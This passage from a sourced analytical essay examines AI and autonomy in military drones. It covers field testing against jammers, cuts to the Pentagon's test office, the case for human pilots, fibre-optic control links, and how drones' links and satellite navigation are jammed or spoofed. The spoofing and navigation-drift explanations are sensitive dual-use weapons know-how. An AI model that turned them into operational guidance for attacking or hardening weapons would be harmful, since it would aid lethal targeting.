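An army can also run a small version of this loop before combat if it has somewhere to jam its own drones. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, tried this in Alaska in June 2025. Five companies spent four days flying drones and testing radios against simulated enemy jammers (Albon 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*).

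For most of the companies, it was their product's first flight outside a laboratory. At first, several drones had trouble holding targets and following routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. DIU officials expected failures and wanted to see whether the engineers could improve their products by the next day. Several companies had made progress by the end.

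Most small firms never get this chance. Anyone who interferes with satellite navigation or radio signals in a test has to satisfy the Pentagon's rules and those of the civil aviation and communications regulators. DIU set up a Range Strike Group in 2025 to identify these obstacles and recommend changes. It also announced Project G.I., a prize competition in which companies demonstrate to military operators drones for small units with disrupted communications.

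Trent Emeneker, who leads several of DIU's autonomy projects, wants engineers to work alongside troops and test in the field "all the time". Such trials can remove the faults that any competent jammer would expose, which shortens the cycle of finding and fixing weaknesses during a war. That cycle is still necessary because trials cannot reproduce a method the enemy has not yet revealed.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

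Hegseth reduced independent testing before he issued the AI strategy. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over inadequately tested weapons, to oversee the armed services' tests independently. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo Hegseth issued on 27 May, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It also ended the office's contractor support within a week, though the office could request some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

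Counts of the original staff differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) reports about 94 people, plus 100 to 200 contractors. A table in the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89, but members of Congress cite the same audit for a figure of 126. The accounts all give 30 as the number of civilian posts remaining in June 2025. By January 2026, that number had risen to 45.

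Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, said the cuts would keep it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reported. Two other former test directors warned that troops could receive new tools that fail when troops need them most.

The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw then fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They also lost access to a central database of test results for about two months.

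By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track acquisition route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The GAO also reported a concern that the armed services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests. It concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings, though this finding does not identify a particular weapon that failed.

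Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Then, on 30 July 2026, the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for new reports but weaker for old ones, which any interested government has had years to copy.

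In a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August, members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to restore the reports, reverse the cuts, and say whether the office still had experts in electronic warfare. An army that intends to repair weapons in use needs these experts as much as one that tests first, because somebody has to work out why a drone failed.

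### Testing and the willingness to use AI

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants faster adoption of military AI but thinks weaker testing could prevent it. He sorts the barriers into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. He would remove much of the bureaucracy but keep and modernise testing and oversight. He argues that if an army fields equipment before it is ready, troops either refuse to use it or face greater risks using it.

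He argues that a cheap drone with narrow functions may need only a field trial by its users, while a platform that carries out complex operations needs much closer scrutiny. He also wants the Pentagon to hire red teams that poison training data and fool sensors as an enemy would. The GAO found in December 2025 that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly during development, which suggests armies can move faster by testing earlier.

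Steckler relies on interviews, past programmes and his own service, so he cannot show how much a given cut in testing would reduce adoption. The warship captain's delay fits his warning, but the Ukrainian soldier's indifference to failure does not, at least for cheap drones.

His most useful case is about feedback. The US Army spent about a decade pairing Shadow reconnaissance drones with Apache helicopters, although the Shadow needed a long launch sequence and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. Field use had exposed the weakness, but the Army did not act on it for years. Officers had few ways to report the problem and good career reasons to report success, and the Army was still publishing praise for the pairing in 2024.

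### Where the loop fails

Engineers can only repair a failure that somebody has noticed and understood. A countermeasure that stops every drone is easy to notice. If attacks normally succeed 70 percent of the time, three failures in a row happen by chance in fewer than 3 percent of cases. A countermeasure that raises the failure rate from 30 to 35 percent is much harder to detect. The increase stands out from chance, by the usual rule of two standard errors, only when

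0.05 ≥ 2 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n)

which requires n, the number of flights, to be at least 336. A unit that flies ten missions a day needs more than a month. An army that pools its records could get there in a day, provided that crews report every loss in the same way. Even then it knows only that something has changed. Jamming often cuts the video just before a drone is lost, so the flights that engineers most need to see may leave the least footage.

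Weapons that armies seldom fire produce even less evidence. At 20 launches a year, 336 launches would take almost 17 years. The American missile-defence system THAAD began testing in 1995 and entered service in 2008, and it still failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020. Its crews cannot wait for combat to reveal such faults, because a missile they fail to intercept may destroy a city or a base. Deliberate tests of such weapons have to provide most of the experience that Ukraine gets from thousands of daily flights.

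The loop also gives no warning of a flaw that the enemy has found but not used. Exploiting the flaw in a minor clash would give engineers a chance to repair it, so an enemy who expects a major war does better to wait. The 20-day repair then starts on the first day of the offensive. Ukraine has had years of continuous fighting to discover what Russia can do, but the United States has no such record against China, which is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms.

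## The case for keeping a person at the controls

A pilot may see through a new trick the first time an enemy uses it, before engineers have footage to retrain a model. Supporters of human control therefore regard a person as the best protection against deceptions that no tester thought of. They also have a practical way to counter jamming without AI, because a pilot can steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable.

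### What a pilot can notice

If a Russian crew puts a plywood howitzer in a snowy field, a recogniser trained on pictures of howitzers may mistake it for a real one, because a good copy has the shapes and textures the recogniser responds to. A pilot can also consider how the gun got there. If no tracks lead to it and the snow around it is untouched, the pilot has reason to be suspicious, even without having heard of plywood howitzers. Pilots know how guns and crews behave partly from ordinary experience, so nobody has to collect training data to teach them this.

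A pilot can also call off an attack for reasons nobody programmed. The truck on the screen may be a real Russian one, but its driver may be waving a white cloth, or children may have gathered around it. Engineers could train software to recognise both scenes, but only if they had thought of them in advance.

A human pilot can also be held responsible for a wrongful strike. Investigators can ask what was on the screen and why the attack went ahead, and a court can punish recklessness. It makes no sense to question or punish a model in this way, and its developers may be able to show that they could not have foreseen the error. The threat of punishment does little against deception, though, because a pilot who was skilfully fooled by the enemy may have done nothing wrong. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is also answerable for that decision.

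Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS studies of Ukrainian and Russian drones, told GZERO Media that recognition software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those involved concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. According to Bondar, a person still gives the final confirmation more for safety than for ethical reasons. The incident shows that software can make this mistake, but it does not show that a tired pilot looking at the same picture would make it less often.

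### Pilots and analysts who hold the view

*Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports the doubts of several Ukrainians with experience of AI targeting. Bohdan, a pilot whose unit had tested an AI targeting system, said it struggled with vehicles driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful when the target was already burning, which is when a pilot needs the least help. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, called fibre optics "far more effective than AI-based targeting".

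Some of these failures may be weak evidence against good software. In 2024 a company sold Ukrainian units cheap guidance kits without any training. The units configured them poorly, the kits performed badly and interest in AI guidance collapsed. The complaint about moving vehicles may also be out of date, since most of the manufacturers in Brave1's trial have now hit a moving target. But that trial did not test guidance in a forest full of puddles or against an enemy trying to hide.

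Bondar, who once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, holds a more limited version of the view. She told a webinar that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise, Defense Daily reported. Her 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine found no true autonomy on the battlefield, mainly because AI was not yet good enough, and that people still made the decisions to attack.

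In her 2026 study of Russia, Bondar found that the V2U was probably fully autonomous, which complicates this judgement. She adds that Russia keeps developing the drone despite the civilian casualties it has caused. An army that tolerates such casualties can field a drone before its software works well, so the V2U is evidence that full autonomy is possible, but not that the technology is good enough for an army that wants to avoid killing civilians.

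### How a fibre-optic drone works

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre thinner than a fishing line. The fibre unwinds as the drone flies and settles behind it, so the drone does not drag the whole length through the air. An onboard converter turns the camera's signal into light, which travels through the fibre to the pilot's control station, and the pilot's commands return the same way. The drone has no radio modules or antennas for its control link, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) explains.

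Radio jamming does not work on a fibre-optic control link because the link has no radio receiver to fill with noise. The drone also sends out no radio video signal that an enemy could use to locate it or its pilot. An enemy can still see the drone, hear it or detect it on radar. In principle, someone could also follow the cable back to the pilot, but they would have to pick it out from the many others now lying along the front. The commander of Ukraine's National Guard compared this spent fibre to a spider's web, according to Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones*.

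The picture stays clear all the way to the target, whereas a radio drone often loses contact near the ground, as the Bumblebee did at Borysivka. This lets the pilot judge the target and turn away until the last moment. Crews can also land the drone beside a road and wait for a vehicle to approach. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) describes Russian "sleeper drones" used for such ambushes.

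Russia first used fiber-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024 in its Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops depended on a single supply route. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* attributes both outcomes partly to the drones. A single supply route is close to ideal for these drones, so the results may not carry over to a front with many routes.

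### What the cable costs

Most units fly fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 km, though some models reach 40 or 50 km. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that 100 km reels are on sale in Russia. The cable also works on fixed-wing aircraft. Martyshchenko reports that the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said in November 2026 that Russian Molniya drones on fibre had appeared on several parts of the front within a few days. He said they flew at about 50 m and reached up to 30 km.

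A spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves the drone less capacity for explosives or a larger battery. If a drone can lift 3 kg, for example, the spool takes up more than a third of that. The spool also shifts the centre of gravity, so manufacturers have to rebalance the aircraft.

The fibre is delicate because it lacks the protective sheath of an ordinary internet cable. A kink, uneven winding or too much tension can ruin a spool, and a fibre that breaks or catches on a branch in flight can end the mission. Most winding machines in Ukraine are homemade, and soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda they still had trouble with fibre unwinding in flight. One crew's vehicle made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

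Fibre has also become expensive, partly because builders of AI data centres want the same flexible type. In May 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said the price of a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to $2,500 (DroneXL, 2026). UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, puts the cable for a 30 km drone at nearly $1,000. An AI guidance module costs $50 to $100, so the cable now costs about ten times as much or more. Some manufacturers have switched to Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300 but put the drone back on a radio link.

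### How many drones use fibre

Estimates of the fibre-optic share of drones are hard to compare because they cover different sets of drones. In 2025, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces estimated that 15 to 20 percent of Russian FPVs were fibre-optic, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. In January 2026, a Ukrainian specialist told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up at most 15 percent of all drones along the front, not only FPVs. In April 2026, StrategyPage's *Winning* gave higher figures of 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia.

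A rough check against production figures suggests that StrategyPage's figure for Ukraine is plausible. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that Ukraine's forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025, and more than 92 percent as many in under four months of 2026. At that pace, deliveries would pass a million in 2026, about a third of the three million FPVs that Ukraine plans to build. For Russia, RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* cites a producer's 2025 claim of more than 50,000 a month. That comes to at least 600,000 a year, or 17 percent of the 3.5 million FPVs Russia plans for 2026, though its output may have grown since the claim was made.

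The effect of the rise in prices is less clear. Zhluktenko said in May that fibre-optic drones were less common on the battlefield than before. But Vivdych (*20% to 70%*, 2026) reports that by September they made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Other forces may have been less able or willing to pay.

### Steering, choosing and finishing

War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. The useful question about any weapon is therefore which tasks a person still performs.

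| Weapon | Who steers | Who chooses the target | Who finishes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| FPV drone with target lock | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Long-range drone with a stored route | Software | Planners, before launch | Software |
| V2U | Software | Probably software | Software |

The argument from human judgement is mostly about choosing the target. A person can recognise a plywood gun or spare a surrendering driver without having to fly the drone. The usual arguments for automation, such as losses to jamming and the skill that manual flying demands, are mostly about steering. An army can accept both by letting software fly the drone while a person chooses the target, which removes much of the apparent conflict between human control and narrow AI. Bondar takes roughly this position, expecting more functions to become autonomous while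 people remain involved.

There is still disagreement about the final approach, after the pilot locks on to a target. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to hit a target 500 m away and 36 seconds to hit one 1 km away. A civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time. A pilot using a fibre link could still steer the drone away, but not a pilot whose radio link the enemy had jammed. Giving up those seconds of control for a better chance of a hit may be reasonable on an empty road at the front but unacceptable in a village street.

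Software can also choose the target while a pilot flies by hand. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief by Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon. A pilot might fly a drone to a point on a map and hit the vehicle that the software had marked there. A rule that only requires a person at the controls would allow this, even though the pilot would hardly have chosen the target.

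### How an enemy can deceive the pilot

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, which CSIS says confuse human operators as well as recognition software. CSIS also says in the study that AI can expose decoys that deceive the human eye, so the study gives little support to the idea that people are generally better at spotting decoys.

How much a pilot helps depends on the quality of the decoys. Suppose that 40 of 100 howitzers are plywood decoys, and that pilots attack every real one. If they recognise half of the decoys, they fly 80 attacks and waste 20. If the enemy improves the decoys until pilots recognise only one in ten, they fly 96 attacks and waste 36. Software that could not tell the difference would waste 40 in either case, so the pilots' advantage would fall from 20 attacks to 4.

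An enemy can also deceive a pilot without putting anything in the field. A falsified digital map could have led the Bumblebee's navigator to confirm the wrong building at Borysivka. A fibre-optic cable makes the video hard to interfere with from a distance, but an intruder in the control station could still replace the live feed with old footage. An enemy could also plant false reports. Griselda, a Ukrainian system that extracts intelligence from chat messages and intercepted calls, puts its findings on a shared map, and operators send drones to check them. A convincing fake message could draw a drone away from where it was needed, even if its pilot found nothing to attack.

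A person who only supervises has less chance to notice a deception. If ten drones need approval within the same minute, their supervisor has six seconds for each. That may be enough to stop an attack on an ambulance, but probably not to notice that a howitzer has no tracks around it, especially since people tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

### Too few pilots and too little time

An FPV pilot has to watch the video and steer continuously, so one pilot usually flies one drone. Euromaidan Press reports that people struggle to operate more than five drones at once, which makes it hard to imagine launching 700 interceptors together, each with its own pilot. Learning to fly by hand also takes many hours of practice, whereas soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS.

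Pilots are also targets. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his forces hit about 10,000 Russian drone operator positions in May, according to Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*. This is Ukraine's own count, and a hit on a position does not necessarily kill the crew, but an army that loses pilots at anything like this rate will struggle to replace them. But remote control keeps soldiers out of the assault itself. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry.

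Some attacks leave no time for a person to decide on each shot. A missile flying at 700 m/s that appears on radar 14 km away arrives in 20 seconds. A crew that needs ten seconds to identify it and approve a shot might stop one missile, but not five that arrive together if each needs its own decision. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review. A commander then has to exercise judgement earlier, in choosing when to switch the system on and which part of the sky it may fire into.

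## Does onboard autonomy leave an enemy less to attack?

A pilot who steers a drone by radio depends on a link that an enemy can jam, listen to or try to take over. An army can protect the link or build a drone that works without one. Supporters of onboard autonomy regard removing the link as a form of hardening, because a drone that receives no commands and sends no video has no radio link to jam. An enemy can still attack the drone's navigation and the software and stored data that replace the pilot.

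### Attacks on radio links

In the best-known breach of a drone's link, militants in Iraq watched live video from American Predator drones using programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95, as Gorman, Dreazen and Cole reported in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). Some of the aircraft sent their video over an unprotected link. American forces discovered the interception in December 2008, when they captured a militant with recordings on his laptop, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* reports that a senior defence official said there was no evidence that militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them.

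Autonomy would not have solved this problem. The Predators needed the link because their reconnaissance flights had to send back video, and encryption would have protected it. An army can do without a link only on a drone that does not have to report back, which mostly means a weapon on a one-way flight.

Jamming has been a far bigger problem for such weapons. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. Of the team's flights, 43 percent hit the intended target and 31 percent failed because of Russian jamming. Another 3 percent failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3 percent because another drone interfered with the signal.

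The link therefore accounted for about 37 of the 57 failures in every 100 flights. If those 37 flights had succeeded as often as the others, the hit rate would have been

43 / (100 − 37) ≈ 68 percent

This is a rough estimate of what the team could have gained from a drone that needed no link, assuming its software flew as well as the pilots did. It leaves out flights the team declined because it knew jammers were on. But commanders also ordered some flights into areas where jamming was almost certain, so better decisions would have prevented part of the loss. Of the 20 failures unrelated to jamming or interference, about half were hits in which the warhead did not explode, which guidance software cannot fix.

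Figures for the whole front are less certain. In 2023 the British think tank RUSI put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month and counted at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. The estimate came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers, as UAS Vision notes. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) reports a Ukrainian official's much lower figure of 40 to 45 a day, about 1,300 a month, but he counted only reconnaissance drones. Neither figure separates losses caused by jamming from other losses. The EurAsian Times' *Russia ‘Smashing’ 330 Ukrainian UAVs Per Day* quotes RUSI as writing that interference with navigation was "contributing to" the losses.

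Armies can also keep improving the radio link. Patt told a committee of the US Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). He said that drone units with their own programmers achieved about 50 percent efficiency, while units that waited for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20 percent. Units with programmers may also have better pilots, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Still, a radio link can remain useful if engineers update it quickly, and a fibre-optic cable avoids radio jamming while keeping a human pilot in control.

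### A shell that never had a link

The American Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates gunners enter before firing. It navigates with inertial sensors, which measure its motion, and corrects their readings with satellite signals. It has no pilot whose commands an enemy could jam, yet Russian jamming appears to have made it almost useless.

A confidential Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells found that the hit rate fell from 55 to 6 percent between January and August 2023, according to a Kyiv Post summary of American press reports. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. These figures are not quite consistent, since a ninefold fall in the hit rate should have raised the cost to about $2.7 million. Patt, citing Jack Watling of RUSI, describes a much faster decline, from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks. The Japan Times (2024) reports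 that, according to two artillery commanders, Ukraine stopped using the shells because of the problem.

Jamming may not explain the whole fall. The study includes a warning that its data for the later months were incomplete. Kyiv Post reports that crews may have skipped part of the laborious programming or started with inaccurate coordinates. It also reports that some foreign munitions that did not use satellites became less effective.

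The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, had similar trouble. After Russia began jamming it, bombs missed by 20 m to about 1.2 km. The US Air Force says half of all JDAMs should land within 5 m of the target with satellite signals, and within 30 m after up to 100 seconds without them. The 30 m figure assumes the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate position at release.

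Losing the signal alone should therefore not make a bomb miss by 1.2 km. Some bombs may have started with an inaccurate position estimate, because Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets may be unable to pass on the encrypted satellite data that Western aircraft provide. Others may have followed false signals. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May 2023, and Ukraine kept using the bomb.

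### How satellite spoofing works

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are weak, so a small transmitter nearby can easily be stronger. A spoofer imitates the signals closely enough for the receiver to lock on to the stronger counterfeits. It then gradually changes the timing of the counterfeits, which moves the computed position without a suspicious jump.

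The autopilot turns the false position into real movement. Let x be the drone's true position, b the false shift and h the point where the autopilot is supposed to hold the drone. The receiver reports x + b, so the autopilot steers until

x + b = h, which means x = h − b

If a spoofer shifts a drone's reported position 10 m north, the autopilot moves the drone 10 m south. The autopilot is working correctly, but it is correcting an error that does not exist.

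Researchers from the University of Texas demonstrated this on a drone at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2012. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes an unmodified civil drone of a type used by police, hovering about 18 m above the ground and 620 m from the transmitter. The false signals made the drone appear to rise, so its autopilot made it descend sharply. A safety pilot stood by to keep it under control. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it is not difficult to crash a drone this way, but that steering one precisely is difficult because the attacker must know its true position to within metres at every moment. *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (Marine Corps Times, 2012) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000.

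A year later the team spoofed a crewed vessel, a 65 m yacht sailing off Italy. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), the crew saw the ship apparently leaving its course and corrected it, but each correction took the ship further off its real course. No alarm sounded. The people on board could feel the yacht turn while the electronic chart showed a straight line, and the yacht ended up hundreds of metres off course.

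A person at the controls therefore gives little protection if they steer by the same false position as an autopilot. Near a coast, the crew might have noticed that the landmarks did not match the chart. An FPV pilot is less vulnerable because they steer by what the camera shows. According to Jajcay, the cheap FPV drones he flew had no satellite receiver for an enemy to spoof.

### Iran's disputed capture of an RQ-170

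In December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170, an American stealth drone operated by the CIA, with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made the drone switch to autopilot and fly home using satellite navigation. He said Iran had then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead of Afghanistan.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, American experts doubt every step of Iran's account. They argue that Iran's radar could hardly have detected a stealth aircraft, that sustained jamming at high altitude is difficult, and that the drone used encrypted satellite signals. Most thought the aircraft had more likely failed and glided to a rough landing. Iran replied that a rough landing would have done more damage, although it had hidden the drone's landing gear from view. A senior American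 official told Fox News the claim was "ludicrous", but Inside GNSS reports that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had offered another explanation by the time of the White Sands test.

Shepard and colleagues also call the Iranian account highly questionable. They mention some experts' suggestion for how Iran could have got around the encryption. If the drone was programmed to fall back on civil signals when it lost the military ones, Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 worked this way, so the case is weak evidence that an enemy can capture a military drone by spoofing.

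The story is still relevant to the argument for removing the link. In the engineer's account, the drone was designed to fly home alone if jammed, so jamming only left it dependent on satellite navigation. Whether or not Iran did this, engineers who add an autonomous mode have to secure whatever that mode relies on.

### Defences against false signals

Encryption works well against forgery. Civil satellite signals follow a public format, so anyone with enough skill can imitate them, whereas military signals contain a code that outsiders cannot predict. But encryption does not stop jamming, because an enemy can drown out a signal with noise without being able to read it.

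Civil signals could carry a digital signature that receivers check. The proposals that Shepard and colleagues reviewed in 2012 left five minutes between checks of each signal. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than 8 km in that time.

A receiver with several antennas can also resist spoofing by measuring the direction of incoming signals and rejecting those from the wrong part of the sky. This works because real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one direction. The same method weakens a jammer on the ground. But it adds weight and cost, and Shepard and colleagues expected even a single-antenna version to make a receiver several times more expensive. This matters more for a $500 strike drone than for a missile.

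A drone can also check its satellite position against readings from its inertial sensors, which need no outside signal. Spoofing still worked on the White Sands drone, which had such sensors. Its software took height from an altimeter but vertical speed from the satellite signals, and falsifying that speed was enough to bring the drone down. A cross-check therefore has to cover every quantity that the software uses to steer.

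Slow spoofing is difficult to detect even with a thorough check. Bhatti and Humphreys studied this problem for ships in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. A ship can compare its satellite position with one estimated from its compass and a log that measures speed through the water, but neither instrument measures drift from ocean currents. If an unknown current might be as fast as 0.5 m/s, the detector has to tolerate a difference of 1,800 m after an hour to avoid false alarms. Spoofing that shifts the position at less than 0.5 m/s therefore looks like drift. Bhatti and Humphreys found that even the best combination of compass, speed log and knowledge of how the ship moves could not reliably detect a subtle attack before the ship was in danger.

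### Finding the way by camera

A drone that does not use satellite signals cannot be misled by false ones. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described how its "middle strike" drones, which hit targets up to 200 km behind the front, navigate by camera (summarised in Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*). The crew loads detailed satellite images before the flight. During the flight, the software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land in the camera's view with those images and takes the best match as the drone's position.

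The drone cannot always find a match, for example above cloud or a large field. It then has to estimate its position from its inertial sensors, and the errors add up. If a sensor overstates acceleration by a constant amount a, the error in position after t seconds is

e = ½at²

so an interval three times as long produces nine times the error. The JDAM's published figure gives a sense of scale. If the whole 30 m error after 100 seconds came from a sensor fault of this kind, it would grow to 270 m after five minutes and about 1.1 km after ten. A cheap drone probably has worse sensors than a JDAM and would drift faster.

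Drift also makes the next match harder. The software has to search a circle on the map whose radius is the largest possible error, so an error of up to 270 m gives it 81 times as much ground to search as an error of up to 30 m. The larger circle will contain more fields and crossroads that look alike. If the software picks the wrong crossroads, it resets the drone's position to the wrong place and may continue from there, treating that position as accurate.

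The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows how far an uncorrected position estimate can drift. In June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The navigation unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, but nobody on the bridge noticed. The error grew to 31 km, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket. Bhatti and Humphreys add that the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, because the system had always been right before.

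Snow can hide the roads and field boundaries that the software needs, and open water has almost no fixed features to match. An ordinary camera doesn't work in the dark. Night lasts about 14 hours in a Ukrainian winter, according to Jajcay, and FPV drones with night vision cost twice as much as those without it. A thermal camera works in the dark, but a warm road may look quite different than it does in a daytime satellite photo.

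War also changes the ground. Shelling flattens villages and cuts new tracks through fields, and the Kakhovka reservoir drained after its dam was destroyed in 2023. Software with an older map would search for a shoreline that no longer exists. Pilots have trouble in snow and darkness too, but a pilot who knows the area can recognise a village even after half its houses have gone.

The ministry gave no figures for the accuracy of its camera navigation. The closest figure Bhatti and Humphreys cite is for vessels that match depth readings to a map of the sea floor. With a map resolution of 20 m, their positions may be accurate to about 10 m if the depth varies enough. A flat sea floor causes the same difficulty for sonar as a snowy plain does for a camera. Some missiles combine methods. Kyiv Post reports that Britain's Storm Shadow, which uses terrain matching alongside satellite navigation,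 has been less susceptible to Russian jamming.

An enemy would struggle to disrupt camera navigation along a whole route, because it would have to hide or alter the landscape for many kilometres. Deceiving the camera at the target is easier, since the enemy only has to change one vehicle's appearance.

### What the enemy can attack instead

The middle-strike drones still need a link for much of the flight, because an operator flies each one to the target area before the onboard software takes over. Russia can therefore jam a drone on the way, but jammers placed around the target are too late, since by then the software is in control.

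A drone without a link also sends back none of the footage that engineers need to fix its model, so camouflage that defeats the software may keep working for longer. The crew learns at most that the drone did not hit anything, and they cannot call it back if its target data turn out to be wrong.

An autonomous drone's stored maps, route and target examples are more valuable to an intruder than the same data on a piloted drone, because the autonomous drone depends on them. An FPV pilot on a short flight can navigate by landmarks and a colleague's instructions. If an intruder altered the autonomous drone's map only slightly, its inertial sensors might not reveal the change.

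Piloted aircraft have vulnerable software too. In 2011 a virus at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan. Removing the pilot's controls would remove that vulnerability, but an autonomous drone needs additional software to navigate and recognise targets, and a planning computer to prepare its missions. Each gives an attacker another possible way in.

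An autonomous drone can also reveal more when it is captured. A crashed FPV drone contains a radio and a flight controller, while an autonomous one may also contain the recognition model, the maps and the route. Russia and Ukraine learn from each other's wrecks. The Iranian engineer said his team had learned about the RQ-170's navigation in the same way, from simpler American drones that Iran had captured or shot down earlier, but his account is doubtful.

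Autonomy does little to protect a drone from guns and missiles. In attacks on well-defended Russian sites, only about 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to a RUSI study described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. But it can help protect the crew. Forces News reports that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators. A crew that does not have to steer the drone can leave the launch site at once.

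For a one-way strike drone on a heavily jammed front, the evidence favours removing the link, at least for the last part of the flight. Jajcay's team lost almost a third of its flights to enemy jamming, whereas there is little public evidence that anyone has tampered with a drone's maps or models. That is only modest reassurance, because an attacker would keep successful tampering secret. The case for removing the link is also weaker for a reconnaissance drone, which has to send its pictures home, and for a weapon that still navigates by satellite.

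The table compares a radio-piloted FPV drone with a drone that flies and attacks without a link.

| Point of attack | Radio-piloted drone | Autonomous drone | Effect of autonomy on the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | An enemy can jam it, intercept video or try to take control | No link to attack, but the crew cannot recall the drone | Disappears |
| Navigation | The pilot steers by landmarks; spoofing matters only if the drone uses satellites | Satellite navigation is open to jamming and spoofing; camera navigation avoids both but can fail over snow, water or changed ground | Remains, in a form that depends on the method |
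| Camera | Decoys and camouflage can deceive the pilot | Decoys and camouflage can deceive the software, with no pilot to check it | Grows |
| Mission data | Little on board for a short flight | Stored maps, route and target examples, which an intruder could alter | Grows |
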